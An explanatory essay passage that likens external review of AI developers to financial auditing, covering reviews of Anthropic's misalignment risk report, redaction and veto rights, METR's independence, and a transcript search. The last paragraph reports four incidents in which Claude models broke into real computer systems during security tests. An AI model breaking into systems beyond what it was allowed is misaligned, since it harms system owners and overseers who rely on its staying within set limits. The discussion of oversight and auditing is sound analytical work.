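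Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An auditor with similarly limited access, who could read Marlow's accounts but not open the ledger or write to the bank, would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

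Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. The right still matters because a reviewer who expects a veto may soften a finding, and readers never see a review that a company has blocked.

Anthropic used its redaction rights on a later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Marlow's bank never sees the auditor's files either, but it can rely on licensing, peer review and the threat of a lawsuit to keep the auditor careful. METR's readers have much less of that protection.

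Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would still fail an accountant's independence test. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. The article is a polemic, but audit rules do cover free benefits and personal relationships. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR, much as Ruth Marlow can replace her auditor.

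An outside reviewer can help before reading anything, because gathering records for the reviewer can expose gaps in an internal search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in July 2026 for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search identified three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The known incidents tested that scan much as planted errors would. The result is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such cases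 would still find all four about 6% of the time.
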